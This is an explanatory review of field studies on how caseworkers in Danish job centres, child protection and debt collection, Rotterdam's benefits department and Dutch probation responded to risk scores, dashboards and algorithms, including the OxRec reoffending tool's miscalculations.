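Flügge and Møller planned to observe how job centres used algorithms for *From Efficiency to Care*, but the pandemic closed the centres. Instead, they telephoned six job consultants in three municipalities every week from 20 April to 26 June 2020. They conducted more than 60 interviews, including a few with officials.

Between 12 March and 15 May, the government suspended most of the usual requirements. Internships stopped, and clients no longer had to talk to the job centre. Flügge and Møller combine the six consultants into one character, "Peter", who normally spends almost half the time in his 25 weekly interviews on clients' rights and obligations. Working from home, the consultants now rang people to ask how they were and to find those who were lonely or vulnerable. They said clients were pleased to hear from them. When the requirements returned,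 the consultants had to go back to explaining obligations, partly so the job centre could sanction people who did not meet them.

The consultants' accounts suggest that the rules had left them less time for care, although clients may also have been unusually glad of a phone call during a lockdown. The researchers did not interview clients, so the consultants are the only source for how the calls went.

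Telephone calls also gave the consultants less information. They often assigned a client to a category after a single call, although job centres usually have up to three months to decide. In person, they would have noticed shaking hands, missing teeth or a smell of alcohol, and used these signs to work out what kind of help someone needed. The casework system had no place for such observations. On the telephone, clients could speak to the consultant on more equal terms but also hide a problem more easily.

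The consultants then had trouble recording the calls. At first they wrote them up as "memos", but about a month later the national agency told them to register the calls as interviews, a category with legal requirements that the calls had not met. The state reimburses job centres according to the number of interviews they hold. "It's only about reimbursement," one consultant said about the extra work. The consultants also worried that, because of the new entries, clients might later have to account for obligations that nobody had explained to them.

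When the requirements resumed, a new law allowed consultants to hold the first official interview by telephone, but the software still warned them that such an interview did not count. One consultant registered hers as an in-person meeting and added a memo saying that it had taken place remotely.

Any model trained on these records will therefore use data in which some voluntary chats are recorded as ordinary interviews and some telephone calls as meetings in person. The pandemic also changed who was unemployed and why. An interviewee at Schultz, a company that sells software to job centres, told Hertz and Zoorob that the pandemic was "a completely different premise" from the one behind the company's model.

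### Predicting the wait

Naja Holten Møller, Irina Shklovski and Thomas Hildebrandt worked with job consultants to study alternatives to the usual risk scores. The University of Copenhagen reports that the consultants worried about how an algorithm's assessment would affect their own judgement, especially of vulnerable people. Petersen and colleagues, who appear to be summarising the same research, write that caseworkers who dealt with long-term unemployed people did not find risk profiles suited to their work. The caseworkers wanted AI to predict waiting times instead, such as how long a client's medical records would take to arrive.

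This forecast would be useful for a "coming" 2.3. The job centre may treat the client as ready for work and expect two applications a week while the documents are pending. If a caseworker knows that the records will probably take four months, they can chase the hospital or plan something realistic in the meantime. A wrong forecast could still upset those plans, but it would not make anyone think less of the client.

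Waiting times matter much less for a healthy client who needs no medical records, and a job centre can't use them to identify which newly unemployed people would benefit from early help. The national agency reasonably wanted to know this. Møller responded that job consultants can often judge whether someone will be out of work for long, because they have experience and meet the person. That may well be true, but the university's article does not compare the consultants' forecasts with their clients' outcomes.

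### Waiting for a risk score, and using one

Hertz and Zoorob, two students, intended to watch caseworkers use a risk score in a small municipal job centre for unemployed graduates. The score was separate from the national agency's tool and belonged to ASTA, an add-on that Schultz sells for its case-management system, Fasit, which two-thirds of Danish job centres used. The launch was running late and the job centre had not yet introduced the score when the students arrived, so the caseworkers told them what they expected of it.

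The students did see caseworkers use other parts of ASTA, including one that suggested vacancies based on a client's qualifications. One caseworker thought a suggestion was a poor match because he knew from talking with the client that she had taken further education to change direction. The suggestion might still have satisfied the rule that she be available for work.

Schultz's product owner described the risk score as a starting point for a dialogue and said that caseworkers misread the percentages. In his view, an estimate of 50 percent really meant "I actually don't know". Such an estimate does leave the outcome of an individual case uncertain, but if 20 of every 100 newly unemployed people stay unemployed for a long time, a client at 50 percent has two and a half times the average risk. That is useful to a job centre deciding who should get extra help. One of the company's product developers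 hoped the score would direct help to the people who needed it most.

The caseworkers also expected to use the score in conversations with clients, but they doubted it would be a neutral starting point. One said a high score might lead him to decide before a meeting that the client lacked motivation, and that the client would notice. He also thought it might prompt him to ask more questions and find out "is it true or not?" An interview can reveal that the data are out of date or that the client starts a new job on Monday, though it can't establish whether a 60 percent risk is true. A colleague wanted to know the reasons behind the score because, without them, she expected to simply look for signs of the predicted risk.

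Much less evidence comes from caseworkers who were shown a risk score. Hertz and Zoorob summarise *Are you green?* (2022), a preliminary study by Flügge and others of a tool that sorted clients into low, medium and high risk. Caseworkers could not always explain why the tool had rated a client high risk, and they could not see 50 of the variables behind the result. They also thought the sizes of the three groups did not match their experience of who found work quickly. Flügge and colleagues had similarly reported in their 2021 article that caseworkers struggled to understand a prediction of long-term unemployment, and that neither they nor their clients could see clearly what it was for.

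Caseworkers' experience is an unreliable check on the size of the risk groups, because they meet a client who is unemployed for two years many times but may see someone who finds work in a month only once. Long-term unemployment can therefore easily seem more common to them than it is. Their difficulty in explaining the result is a more serious problem in this job, because a job consultant may have to make sense of a strange score in front of the client, whereas Allegheny's screeners could puzzle over one among themselves.

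## Danish social workers and debt collectors while algorithms were being developed

In 2018 every party in the Danish parliament agreed that future laws must be "digital-ready", written so that computers can do as much of the casework as possible. One of the seven principles for such laws puts objective criteria, such as an income limit, ahead of discretion. The national tool for predicting long-term unemployment was then three years old, and some municipalities were developing their own algorithms.

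Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation*, argue that this policy drew on a "myth of discretion", the belief that a social worker's judgement is subjective, random and inferior to automation. People in the public debate had asked whether an algorithm should decide to remove a child from home, and whether it would do better than a "random social worker" who "feels like it".

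Some managers had similar doubts about frontline staff. Pors, Pedersen and Kirkegaard (2023), in *Drømmen om datadrevet velfærd* ("The Dream of Data-Driven Welfare"), observed presentations by municipal managers and consultants about AI in employment services. The managers thought frontline judgement relied too much on experience, personal coping strategies and professional interests, and so failed to meet citizens' needs. The article, in the Danish journal *Politica*, is evidence of how managers saw caseworkers but doesn't include accounts from the caseworkers themselves.

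### One decision in a family department

Petersen and colleagues spent four weeks between autumn 2017 and spring 2018 in a municipality's administration, mainly with the social workers who help vulnerable children and families. They followed five of the 35 social workers through full working days, attended ten meetings and held 21 interviews. They describe no algorithm in use there, so the study covers the work a tool would have to take over.

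One social worker, referred to as Laura, had to find a home for a 16-year-old girl who had spent her whole life in foster families. The girl was happy where she was, but during a routine review of the foster family's contract, the municipality could not reach an agreement that would legally let her stay another year. Staff decided to move her to a new foster family, and she formally complained. Laura went to talk to her and suggested a room of her own, with financial support. The girl thought about it, accepted and withdrew the complaint.

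The decision had several parts, and software could help with some of them much more than others:

| Part of the decision | What settled it | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the girl could stay | The rules on foster contracts, after negotiations failed | Warn staff early that a contract is ending |
| Which placements were possible | A list in the law | Show the list |
| Whether a room of her own would suit her | Laura's judgement, what colleagues had accepted before, and the girl's own wishes | Show how similar placements turned out, if the files record it |
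| Whether the municipality would pay | A manager's approval | Forward the request, or approve it below a fixed sum |

Whether to give the girl her own room is the hardest decision to automate. Laura did not think the law set a minimum age. She probably wouldn't have considered it for a girl of 14 or 15, although she knew that some children of that age could manage and some 17-year-olds could not. Lawmakers could make the decision digital-ready by setting the age at 16. The rule would apply equally to every child, but it would let an immature 17-year-old live alone and turn away a capable girl of 15. A model trained on earlier placements by Laura and her colleagues might learn a similar cut-off. Somebody would still have to talk to the girl, whose agreement ended the dispute.

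Approving spending automatically would remove a check by managers, although it looks simpler. Almost every plan for a child costs money, so a manager had to look at nearly all of them. This sometimes caused delays, but many social workers accepted it because it helped them treat families equally. They also took difficult cases to weekly team meetings, partly for the same reason.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that discretion is collaborative rather than one person's arbitrary choice. Their evidence supports this for many decisions, but one social worker said they did not have to consult anyone about a funding request if they thought the family clearly shouldn't get the money. Colleagues would therefore tend to miss cases where a social worker was confident but wrong. The researchers also did not compare how different social workers would decide the same case, so they could not determine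 how random the decisions were.

Some of their findings even support more standardisation. Social workers had no common way of keeping records. One laughingly admitted to having just a "long list of documents", and finding a particular one could take a long time. Filing rules would probably help whoever took over a case, and would not affect judgements about the child.

It would be much riskier to standardise the judgement that a child must leave home. Another social worker, Anna, recommended removing three children whose parents refused to give them up. The municipality's committee for children and young persons rejected her recommendation, so Anna and her managers contacted the Social Appeals Board. The board also thought the case did not yet meet the legal criteria for a forced removal, but it was worried enough to want the parents' abilities investigated. The investigation concluded that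 the children could not live at home, and the committee then approved the placement.

A model trained on the committee's decisions would learn from one refusal and one approval for the same children. The second decision depended on information that existed only because people kept worrying after the first. A risk score might have prompted them to investigate sooner, but they would still have needed to investigate.

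Petersen and colleagues also argue that discretion, by definition, cannot be automated, because it would then no longer be discretion. This follows from the meaning of the word, but it leaves open whether an automated decision would be worse for a child.

### Tools for reports about children at risk

Danish agencies received 138,099 notifications, their term for referrals, in 2021, up from 97,288 in 2015. They must assess the severity of each one within 24 hours. Ratner and Schrøder (2023), in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services*, examine all four Danish attempts to develop algorithms for child protection between 2017 and 2022, none of which reached full use. They conducted 39 interviews with people such as project leaders, data scientists and municipal directors. Their account of what caseworkers thought of the tools is second-hand, drawn from managers and evaluation reports.

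Caseworkers never got to use the best-known model, which the municipality of Gladsaxe was developing to find children at risk before anyone reported a concern. It would have combined data held by several departments, including records of parents' unemployment and missed dental appointments. A caseworker would then have offered the family voluntary help, and would have had to explain to the parents why they were being contacted when nobody had reported them. The head of child protection stressed that staff would see only the few children the algorithm picked out. Gladsaxe did not get the legal exemption it needed to combine the data, and it shelved the unfinished model after a public controversy over surveillance in 2018.

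The RISK research project developed a model to help caseworkers assess notifications about children. Critics found that it tended to rate neglect as more severe the older the child was, and they worried that caseworkers would adjust their decisions to match its scores. After a dispute over whether the law allowed a test on real cases, the researchers chose workshops where caseworkers would use artificial data.

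Two municipalities that Ratner and Schrøder do not name got further. One received about 7,000 notifications a year and built a model to identify the urgent ones. The head of strategy compared it to an experienced senior employee whom caseworkers could consult. But the project team worried that the model would influence decisions, so caseworkers saw its results only at weekly meetings, after they had prioritised the notifications. The final evaluation reported rather low accuracy and a lack of trust among caseworkers. If the model was often wrong, their distrust was sensible and need not be put down to resistance to technology.

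The other municipality's model searched an inbox for notifications containing words that suggested urgency. The project manager introduced it to a test team of administrative caseworkers as a new colleague, "Naomi Notifications", who needed training like an intern. Managers wanted the team to check the model's precision closely for three months. According to the evaluation, the caseworkers saw it as a search function, like the one in a word processor, and did not think it could improve.

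The evaluators treated this as a failure of the training strategy, but the caseworkers' description seems fair for a program that looked for words in emails. The caseworkers may also have seen little reason to spend time correcting it. The project manager said the team eventually stopped using the program because it had begun marking emails incorrectly. A new manager questioned the cost of 40,000 kroner a year, and the municipality ended the project in 2022.

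### Sorting callers by "readiness to pay"

There is much better evidence of how a group of debt collectors responded to an algorithm. For *Angry Citizens and Black Belt Employees* (2024), Justesen and Plesner spent 12 months in 2018 and 2019 visiting an office that collects unpaid parking tickets, day-care bills and other public debts. They sat beside the collectors, listened to 278 calls and held 22 interviews. The researchers work in Copenhagen but anonymise the office as a "Scandinavian" organisation, so it may not be in Denmark.

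The office had about 30 caseworkers, who explained bills over the phone and helped people arrange to repay in instalments. Its new algorithm used information such as a caller's debts and payments over the previous two years to estimate whether the call would lead to a repayment agreement. It classed callers as having high, medium or low "readiness to pay", or as unknown. Managers had considered calling this "willingness to pay" instead.

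When a person called and entered their identification number, the software was designed to direct the call to a suitable caseworker and display an icon: a happy face with a thumb up for high readiness, a semi-happy face for medium, or a frowning face with a thumb down for low. Managers wanted caseworkers to spend less time on the low group and more on the medium group, whom a good conversation might persuade to pay. Both managers and staff insisted that every citizen was entitled to equal service, which is hard to reconcile with deciding in advance whose calls should be short.

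One project manager said that the likelihood of a low-readiness caller ever making an instalment plan was "zero". Acting on a prediction like this can make it look correct. Suppose 20 of every 100 such callers would agree to a plan after a ten-minute call, but only 2 would after a two-minute call. If caseworkers keep the calls short, the recorded success rate will be 2 percent, and managers may conclude that longer calls would have wasted time.

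Caseworkers took the frowning face to mean that the caller was angry, which was not its intended meaning. They called it "the angry one", or the "red smiley" although it was yellow. One described taking a sip of water before answering, and another stopped handling emails to concentrate on the call. But callers were very rarely angry, and Justesen and Plesner saw no connection between the icons and the emotions callers expressed. Many callers were ringing about a mistake by the authorities, which had little to do with their readiness to pay.

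Once a conversation began, caseworkers mostly ignored the icon and dealt with the caller's question. The office had given them standard phrases for each category, but the researchers never saw anyone use them. Interviews alone would have made the icons seem more influential than they were. The observations can't rule out smaller effects, such as caseworkers being slightly less patient with callers they expected to be difficult.

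### How the staff got categories too

To match callers with suitable caseworkers, managers also had to sort the caseworkers into groups. Staff already had an informal ranking. They knew who handled calls fastest, and colleagues and managers often praised one man as the best on the phones. The algorithm project gave managers a reason to create formal "match groups".

Managers disagreed about whether these groups were a ranking. One said that new employees would enter at the "lowest level" and work their way up. Another said that managers had to tell staff repeatedly, "This is not good-better-best." The second manager recalled that staff found the sorting unpleasant at first because they felt ranked, but accepted it after the explanation.

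The staff seemed to accept the groups but still see them as a ranking. They called the top group "black belt" and its members "supermen". One employee expected to be in the middle group because they lacked the years of experience needed for a black belt. Another described being on a step of a staircase and wanting to move up, but later insisted that the groups were only about different strengths. An employee who was unsure how managers had sorted everyone said that the people at the top sometimes gave callers exactly the same answers as the rest.

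Some caseworkers also misunderstood how callers would be matched with staff. They took the repayment forecast as a ranking of how difficult callers were, and ranked each other by who could cope with the most difficult ones. They therefore assumed that the best colleagues would handle the low-readiness callers. Managers had planned to use their most persuasive staff for the medium group and considered it a waste to give them low-readiness callers.

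Justesen and Plesner call this "cascading classifications", meaning that one way of sorting people leads to others that nobody built into the algorithm. The term fits what happened to the labels, but it is less clear that the project changed what colleagues thought of each other, since they already had a shared idea of who was best.

### Missing icons and plans for version 2.0

The tool itself worked badly. *Digitalize and deny* (Plesner and Justesen, 2023), an earlier article about the project, describes a manager who sat beside an employee several months after the launch and did not see a single icon. The algorithm was not active on every workstation, and the staff had carried on without noticing. Managers had been frustrated that some employees ignored the icons, and had described some staff as "resistant to change", but at least some of the employees who seemed to ignore the icons may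 not have had them on their screens.

The matching was unreliable too. A whiteboard was meant to show who took which calls each day, but it listed people who were ill or had gone home. Caseworkers instead arranged cover by talking across the open-plan office.

Managers and staff also disagreed about whether the tool saved time. At one meeting, a team leader presented a slide showing that calls had become much shorter, with the words "loud applause". The caseworkers explained that they had received an unusual number of calls meant for another unit and had quickly passed them on. In a hypothetical office that takes 100 calls averaging eight minutes, adding 30 misdirected calls of one minute each would lower the average to about 6.4 minutes without anyone working faster.

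Many of the staff said the icons made their work easier or helped them prepare, while others thought the algorithm slowed them down. One employee blamed herself when an icon failed to appear, suggesting she had picked up the phone too quickly. Another, who was thinking of resigning before the launch, liked the idea of knowing the callers better but said he could form an opinion from their data in two seconds without an icon.

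The researchers gave managers an analysis of more than 200 calls, in which the algorithm's categories rarely matched what the call was about. This mismatch does not directly test the algorithm's prediction, because a caller might ask about a mistake and still agree to pay. A better test would compare how often callers in each category set up a repayment agreement. But a manager conceded that the project team had made similar observations and found that the project did "not match reality at all". The manager still planned to apply for money to use a "version 2.0" on more phone lines.

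Plesner and Justesen interpret this as a form of denial, to which managers and staff contributed differently. Managers had promoted the algorithm as a flagship project, so they probably had more at stake than caseworkers, who could ignore a bad icon.

### Whose work managers could see

Managers at the debt office could already look up how long each caseworker spent on calls and overhear conversations in the open office. The match groups added a formal judgement of each person's skills. But the managers' figures did not show that calls were short because callers had reached the wrong unit, or that some employees had no icons. Managers learned these things by asking staff or sitting next to them.

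The two municipal tools for sorting notifications also led managers to look more closely at staff. In the municipality with the weekly meetings, managers came to value the model because it helped them reflect on how caseworkers set priorities. The project manager responsible for "Naomi Notifications" said it helped them learn how employees react to machine learning. Managers could therefore use a tool to study staff even when it did little for the staff's own work. In the family department without an algorithm, managers learned how social workers reasoned mainly from funding requests and the cases social workers discussed with them.

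Caseworkers at the debt office could not expect managers' choices about the algorithm to become equally visible. When the researchers asked a manager and another member of the project group how the algorithm weighted its data, both tried to explain but gave up.

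## Work coaches and a performance dashboard in Rotterdam

In 2021, Rotterdam's Work and Income department introduced a dashboard that displays and filters information about people on benefits. It does not predict what will happen to them, and it is separate from the model the city used between 2018 and 2021 to select benefit recipients for re-examination. But like a risk score, it can change how caseworkers do their job, because their manager can see their performance on it.

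The caseworkers here are work coaches, who help unemployed people on benefits find jobs. Kersing's doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State* (March 2026), has two chapters on them. Kersing and colleagues first published these chapters as articles, one in 2022 on how coaches see their role and the other, *Dashboard-driven change* (2025), on relations among the staff. Both use the same fieldwork from September and October 2021, so the later article is a second analysis, not a follow-up.

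The researchers followed 12 teams and interviewed 34 people: 16 work coaches, eight team managers and ten quality officers, who check the team's data and service. They also observed about nine hours of meetings and workshops. Most of the coaches interviewed had an extra role in introducing the dashboard, and only five were regular work coaches, according to the 2025 article. Resistance was most common among regular coaches, but few were interviewed, so much of the evidence about it comes from their managers and more enthusiastic colleagues. The researchers did not watch coaches with clients, so they relied on coaches' own accounts of entering data.

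### From a conversation to a percentage

A new client fills in an online form and has an intake meeting before going to a coach. The coach collects more details through a questionnaire and a first conversation, then decides on a plan of action and how often to be in contact. Coaches enter this information in the department's main database, which supplies the dashboard's data.

The dashboard gives a coach an overview of their caseload, including clients' age, gender and marital status, when the coach was last in touch with them, and whether a CV or plan of action is missing. The coach can filter for clients they have not seen for three months, or for those with a driving licence if a vacancy requires one.

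Team managers and quality officers monitor the coaches through their own linked dashboards, which show how complete each coach's records are and how many clients have left benefits for work. Coaches also receive a weekly list of missing data that names the people responsible. When the dashboard was new, the department ran eight-week "sprints" to improve one kind of information at a time, such as CVs.

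Suppose two coaches have 120 clients each. One has an up-to-date plan of action on file for 114 of them. The other has up-to-date plans for 84, because she spent several mornings with clients in crisis and fell behind on her records. The manager sees 95 percent and 70 percent. The second figure would be the same if she had neglected her work, so the manager has to ask her or look at the files to learn the reason.

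### Why managers wanted it

Rotterdam has more unemployed people on benefits than any other Dutch city. In 2015 the national government, trying to save money, gave municipalities more responsibility for social policy and expected them to provide services more efficiently. Rotterdam's leaders aimed to reduce the number of people on benefits to 30,000 by the end of 2021, but revised the goal because of the pandemic. The city government's *Monitor Werk & Inkomen* counts 34,624 benefits at the end of 2021 and 32,975 a year later. The fall in 2022 was larger than planned, but the count does not show whether the dashboard contributed to it.

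Managers also had a good practical reason to want a better overview. Coaches had about 120 clients each, which most considered too many to know well. Some coped by first helping people who were ready for a job, because they needed less time. Others mainly helped clients who contacted them. A quiet client with complicated problems could easily wait for months. The three-month filter directly addressed this problem. Most interviewees, including coaches who otherwise saw little use for the dashboard, agreed that the filter helped make sure nobody was forgotten.

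The process manager, who led the project, promised that coaches would "work smarter, not harder". She argued that data would help them tailor their services to each client. Many coaches said the dashboard had instead left them with less time for clients. They estimated that administration related to it took up 70 to 80 percent of their time.

If a coach with 120 clients works 36 hours a week and spends a quarter of that time with clients, each client gets just under an hour every three months. A caseload of 80, which coaches thought manageable, would raise this to almost an hour and a half without any change to the software. But the coaches estimated the share of time they spent with clients rather than measuring it, and there is no comparable figure from before the launch, so it is unclear how much of their time the dashboard took up.

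### Client coaches and caseload managers

Kersing explains the different reactions through role identity, or how professionals see themselves and their work. "Client coaches" see personal contact as the core of the job and want to help each person in depth. "Caseload managers" also value contact, but they think more about the whole group and want to help as many people as possible. A coach can fall anywhere on the scale between these two types.

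Coaches closer to the caseload-manager end liked the dashboard. One described themselves as very structured and enjoyed keeping the numbers tidy. Another could respond to vacancies faster with it. These coaches did not feel that the weekly lists were meant to control them, and they found that the monthly conversations with their manager helped them improve their work. They complained that the dashboard did not show clients' work experience, skills or job preferences, so they still had to search for these by hand in the main database, often without enough time.

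Client coaches used the dashboard much less. Only a small minority refused to use it at all, and the others typically completed their assigned tasks out of a sense of duty. Specialised teams, which worked with asylum seekers, former prisoners and people with several serious problems, were especially sceptical. Some staff compared working with the dashboard to "mass production" and thought it particularly harmful for clients who needed a lot of attention.

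The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed the two categories from the same interviews in which coaches discussed the dashboard. A coach who said that numbers got in the way of helping people would probably be classed as a client coach, so the link between role and attitude is partly built into the categories. Skills also mattered, as some coaches felt they lacked the digital and analytical ability to use the dashboard, and one rated themselves six out of ten. Training might help a coach who struggles with filters, but would not persuade one who thinks the work itself is misguided.

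The thesis's conclusion also describes caseload managers less generously than its earlier chapter does. It associates them with quick returns to the labour market, a focus it says is increasingly replacing personal attention. In the earlier chapter, these coaches cared about contact and believed, perhaps wrongly, that better records would help job seekers.

### Complete records and good service

Staff had few concrete rules for using the dashboard well, so they had to work out rules as they used it. Kersing and colleagues identify disputes over data quality, service provision and what the data represent.

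Managers wanted complete and correct data because the filters are of little use without it. A coach can't find every client with a driving licence if that field is blank for half the caseload. Client coaches objected to the effect on their conversations. One said that the first meeting with a new client was about ticking all the boxes, including some that did not matter for that person, and that there was no time to get to know them until the second meeting. Some coaches worked this way to stay off the weekly list.

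Others postponed data entry or recorded the bare minimum to have more time with clients. A team manager said some were waiting for extra administrative staff to enter the data, or saw little point in filling in a system the department was going to replace. Some coaches also kept unofficial "shadow lists" because they doubted the dashboard was useful.

Even supporters of the dashboard sometimes entered data mainly to avoid attention. One superuser, a coach who also taught colleagues to use the dashboard, admitted to completing records to keep a manager from asking questions and called this "filling just for the sake of filling". Foster-care workers in Wisconsin changed answers to get money or a placement for a child, whereas the superuser's entries benefited only the superuser, although they might still have been accurate.

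A list of missing data shows empty fields but not wrong answers. Quality officers found incorrect and contradictory information in files, and some coaches did not know how the dashboard defined its terms. A coach who wants to stay off the list has more reason to fill in a box than to check that the answer is right. The weekly lists could therefore make the records more complete without making them much more accurate.

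The dispute over service provision was about whether even perfect data would show that a coach had done a good job. A team manager gave the example of conversations about education, which interested an alderman (a member of the city's executive). A coach could ask whether a client wanted education, enter "yes" and have a conversation on record, but the manager wondered whether the client had felt heard. Quality officers and some other managers shared the coaches' concern.

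Kersing later uses this example as evidence that politicians pushed for data before an election to show what they had achieved. However, the manager's quoted remarks mention the alderman's interest but not an election. They are better evidence that a count can replace the purpose of a conversation than that politicians had electoral motives.

### Who appears in the filter

Few staff discussed what the dashboard left out about clients' lives. One coach said that single mothers with young children were a visible group and got plenty of help, but nobody knew whether any single fathers needed it too. A team manager worried that staff might overlook everything else by concentrating on what they already considered important.

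In the most troubling example, coaches went along with employers' preferences for a particular age or gender, which employers may not ask for in a job advertisement. Coaches knew that some employers wanted men between 27 and 35 for heavy work in the port. For healthcare jobs, employers often wanted women without children, because they could work outside normal hours. Coaches followed these preferences because they expected employers to reject anyone else, and because sending unsuitable candidates could make it harder to place other clients with the same employer later.

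The coaches' reasoning is understandable, and acting on it may have got some people into work sooner, but it also made the coaches part of the employers' discrimination. The dashboard made the employers' preferences quicker to apply, since coaches could select clients by age and other characteristics in a few clicks. A 45-year-old man whom a coach filtered out would probably never hear about the vacancy, so he could not challenge the decision, and the city's leaders would see only that the coach had filled a job.

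### Managers, quality officers and colleagues who check

The process manager was a former work coach who had convinced former colleagues to hire her to design and introduce the dashboard. She had little power to force people to use it, so she relied on volunteers and hoped that others would follow. Within each team, she set up a smaller group to promote the dashboard, and gave its members new tasks:

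| Role | Intended task | What some people did in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | Support coaches and spend less time on individual files | Took back some of the monitoring |
| Quality officer, a new position | Monitor data and service, and coach the team | Offered support and left criticism of the figures to the manager |
| Key-user, an experienced coach | Collect requests for changes to the dashboard | Gained influence over what colleagues had to record |
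| Superuser, also an experienced coach | Teach colleagues to use it | Checked colleagues' scores |

Before the dashboard, a team manager might give each coach ten files a week and review the coach's choices. With the dashboard, coaches had their own caseloads and decided whom to see first. One manager said that monthly conversations had become more about how the coach was doing and what they could improve together. This could give coaches more independence, and many of their fears that the dashboard was only there to control them faded.

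But somebody still had to talk to coaches about poor figures, and neither managers nor quality officers were keen to do it. Most quality officers had been coaches themselves. One saw it as the manager's job, not a quality officer's, to tell people they were at 30 percent when they should have been at 80. Managers and quality officers both preferred to be the supportive one, so the official division of tasks does not reliably show who would confront a coach.

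Some superusers were less reluctant. One regularly compared colleagues' scores and got calls when the team was not doing well. Another secretly checked the quality officer's lists and complained that they duplicated work. Monitoring no longer required a senior position, because an enthusiastic colleague could also look up what a coach had failed to record.

Many of the people who promoted the dashboard thought comparing results was healthy. One key-user would ask a colleague with a higher score how they did it. A team manager enjoyed seeing a team match or beat similar teams in the number of people who found work. But a regular coach described the comparison as "like a battle" and found it uncomfortably intimate to have unfinished tasks visible. This difference is not surprising, since people who had volunteered to work with data were more likely to enjoy having colleagues see their results.

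*Dashboard-driven change* argues that the competition led coaches to choose clients who were easy to help, but its evidence is thin. The coach it quotes talks first about concentrating on the clients who need the most attention, then about tending to focus on people who will make progress. Coaches also said they put job-ready clients first because of their workload, which they would have reason to do even without a dashboard. A figure for people leaving benefits could strengthen the temptation to favour these clients, but the interviews don't separate its effect from the effect of having 120 clients.

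Coaches disagreed about whether the dashboard gave them more freedom. One superuser liked being able to look things up without depending on anyone else. A key-user saw the figures as "positive control", because in the past only managers had an overview of the caseload and nobody could refute what people said. Now coach and manager could look at the same numbers. This is a strong argument for the dashboard, especially if a coach's manager has an unfair impression of their work and the figures include what the coach does well.

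A team manager reported the opposite complaint from the team, that they had lost all sense of autonomy and were just updating lists. Officially, these coaches still decided each client's plan. The lists mostly affected how they spent their day. Screeners in Allegheny County felt similar pressure when analysts counted their overrides, but in Rotterdam the pressure came from missing records, so coaches could face it without disagreeing with a recommendation. The coaches mostly described being questioned, compared and put on a list, not formally punished. One regular coach was unhappy that so few of their clients left benefits, but said the manager did not attach much importance to the number.

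Specialised teams had the least influence over the dashboard. Key-users could request a new field or another change, but the data team would make it only if it was useful to all the teams. This kept the dashboard consistent, but a change that mattered to coaches working with former prisoners was unlikely to be made if most other coaches did not need it. The process manager eventually excluded two specialised teams from the project.

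One regular coach had seen other new systems fade away after two years and had learned to go along with them without much enthusiasm. The dashboard lasted longer, and the department was still using it when Kersing and colleagues wrote their 2025 article, even though the process manager had left after the launch.

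## Dutch probation officers and a reoffending score that was wrong for years

Dutch probation officers had less choice about using their risk tool than Rotterdam's work coaches had about their dashboard. From 2018 until February 2026, they had to run the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool (OxRec) for every suspect or offender they advised on. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software had calculated reoffending scores incorrectly since its launch.

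The public learned of this on 12 February 2026 from *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate. It covers the three organisations that make up the probation service: Reclassering Nederland, the Salvation Army's probation branch and a foundation for offenders with addictions. The inspectors read the source code and training material, and interviewed managers, technical staff and five officers.

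### Where the score enters the advice

A probation officer's advice can influence the sentence a prosecutor asks for, and a judge may consider it when deciding on prison or early release. The officer describes the person's circumstances, estimates the risk of reoffending and recommends conditions that could reduce it, such as treatment or a ban from a certain place. The judge also considers the offence.

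To prepare the advice, the officer talks to the person and to people who know them, looks up judicial records, and works through a structured assessment called the RISC. The RISC covers nine areas of life, including housing, money, friends, addiction and attitude. The officer then answers OxRec's 13 multiple-choice questions, including ones about age, time in detention, earlier violence, income and neighbourhood.

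OxRec estimates the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one and two years. It also rates the risk as low, medium or high. For any new offence within two years, "medium" starts at 30 percent and "high" at 50. For violence, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 percent. A person with a 36 percent chance of any new offence and a 7 percent chance of a violent one is therefore rated medium risk for any offence and low risk for violence.

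Immediately after showing this result, the software prompts the officer for a final judgement. The officer can depart from the OxRec result but has to give reasons. Either way, the software copies the percentages and categories into the report. According to the service's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, the client, the prosecutor and the judge receive them. The Inspectorate found references to OxRec estimates in 97 published court rulings, and Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

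### What was wrong with it

Researchers at Oxford built the tool from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. When they tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they lowered everyone's predicted risk but kept the Swedish weights. The tool also ranked people less accurately than in Sweden, with 0.68 instead of 0.75 on the accuracy measure used for the Colorado model.

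The probation service then made mistakes of its own when it built the tool into its software. The most serious was swapping the formulas for detained and non-detained people, which lowered the estimates for the first group and raised them for the second. The second group also includes convicted people who did not go to prison, though some news reports called the two groups prisoners and suspects. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, which happened to cancel out the swap for them.

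The weight for drug problems was wrong too. In a model of OxRec's type, the standard formula for the probability is

$$p = 1 - S^{\,e^{z}},$$

where *z* is the sum of the weights for a person's answers and *S* is the chance that someone with a *z* of 0 does not reoffend. For general reoffending, drug misuse should have added 0.571 to *z*, but the software added 0.512. Leaving aside the Dutch recalibration, this would turn a correct estimate of 40 percent into about 38. No officer could have spotted that by looking at the screen.

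Two of the original questions were missing from the software. The service had removed migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination, so the software gave everyone the same fraction of that question's weight. The Dutch test data had no information about severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software assumed nobody had one. An officer with a psychotic client had nowhere to enter this, and the estimate came out lower than it would have under the developers' model.

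### A quarter, 21 percent and 6 percent

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated each result twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The percentages were never exactly right, but often the category was still the same:

| Category compared with the intended one | Any new offence | Violent offence |
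|---|---|---|
| Same | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category for any new offence was therefore wrong in about 21 percent of combinations. The category for violence was wrong in only about 6 percent, because the two swapped formulas differ less for violent reoffending.

News reports gave a higher figure. Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, a repost of a story by the broadcaster NOS, reports that almost a quarter of the calculations were wrong. Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) refers to about a quarter of the officers' advice. An MP then attributed "about a quarter" to the Inspectorate in written questions. State Secretary Van Bruggen, the junior minister responsible, replied with the figures of 21 and 6 percent. The lower house published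 the questions and answers as *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026).

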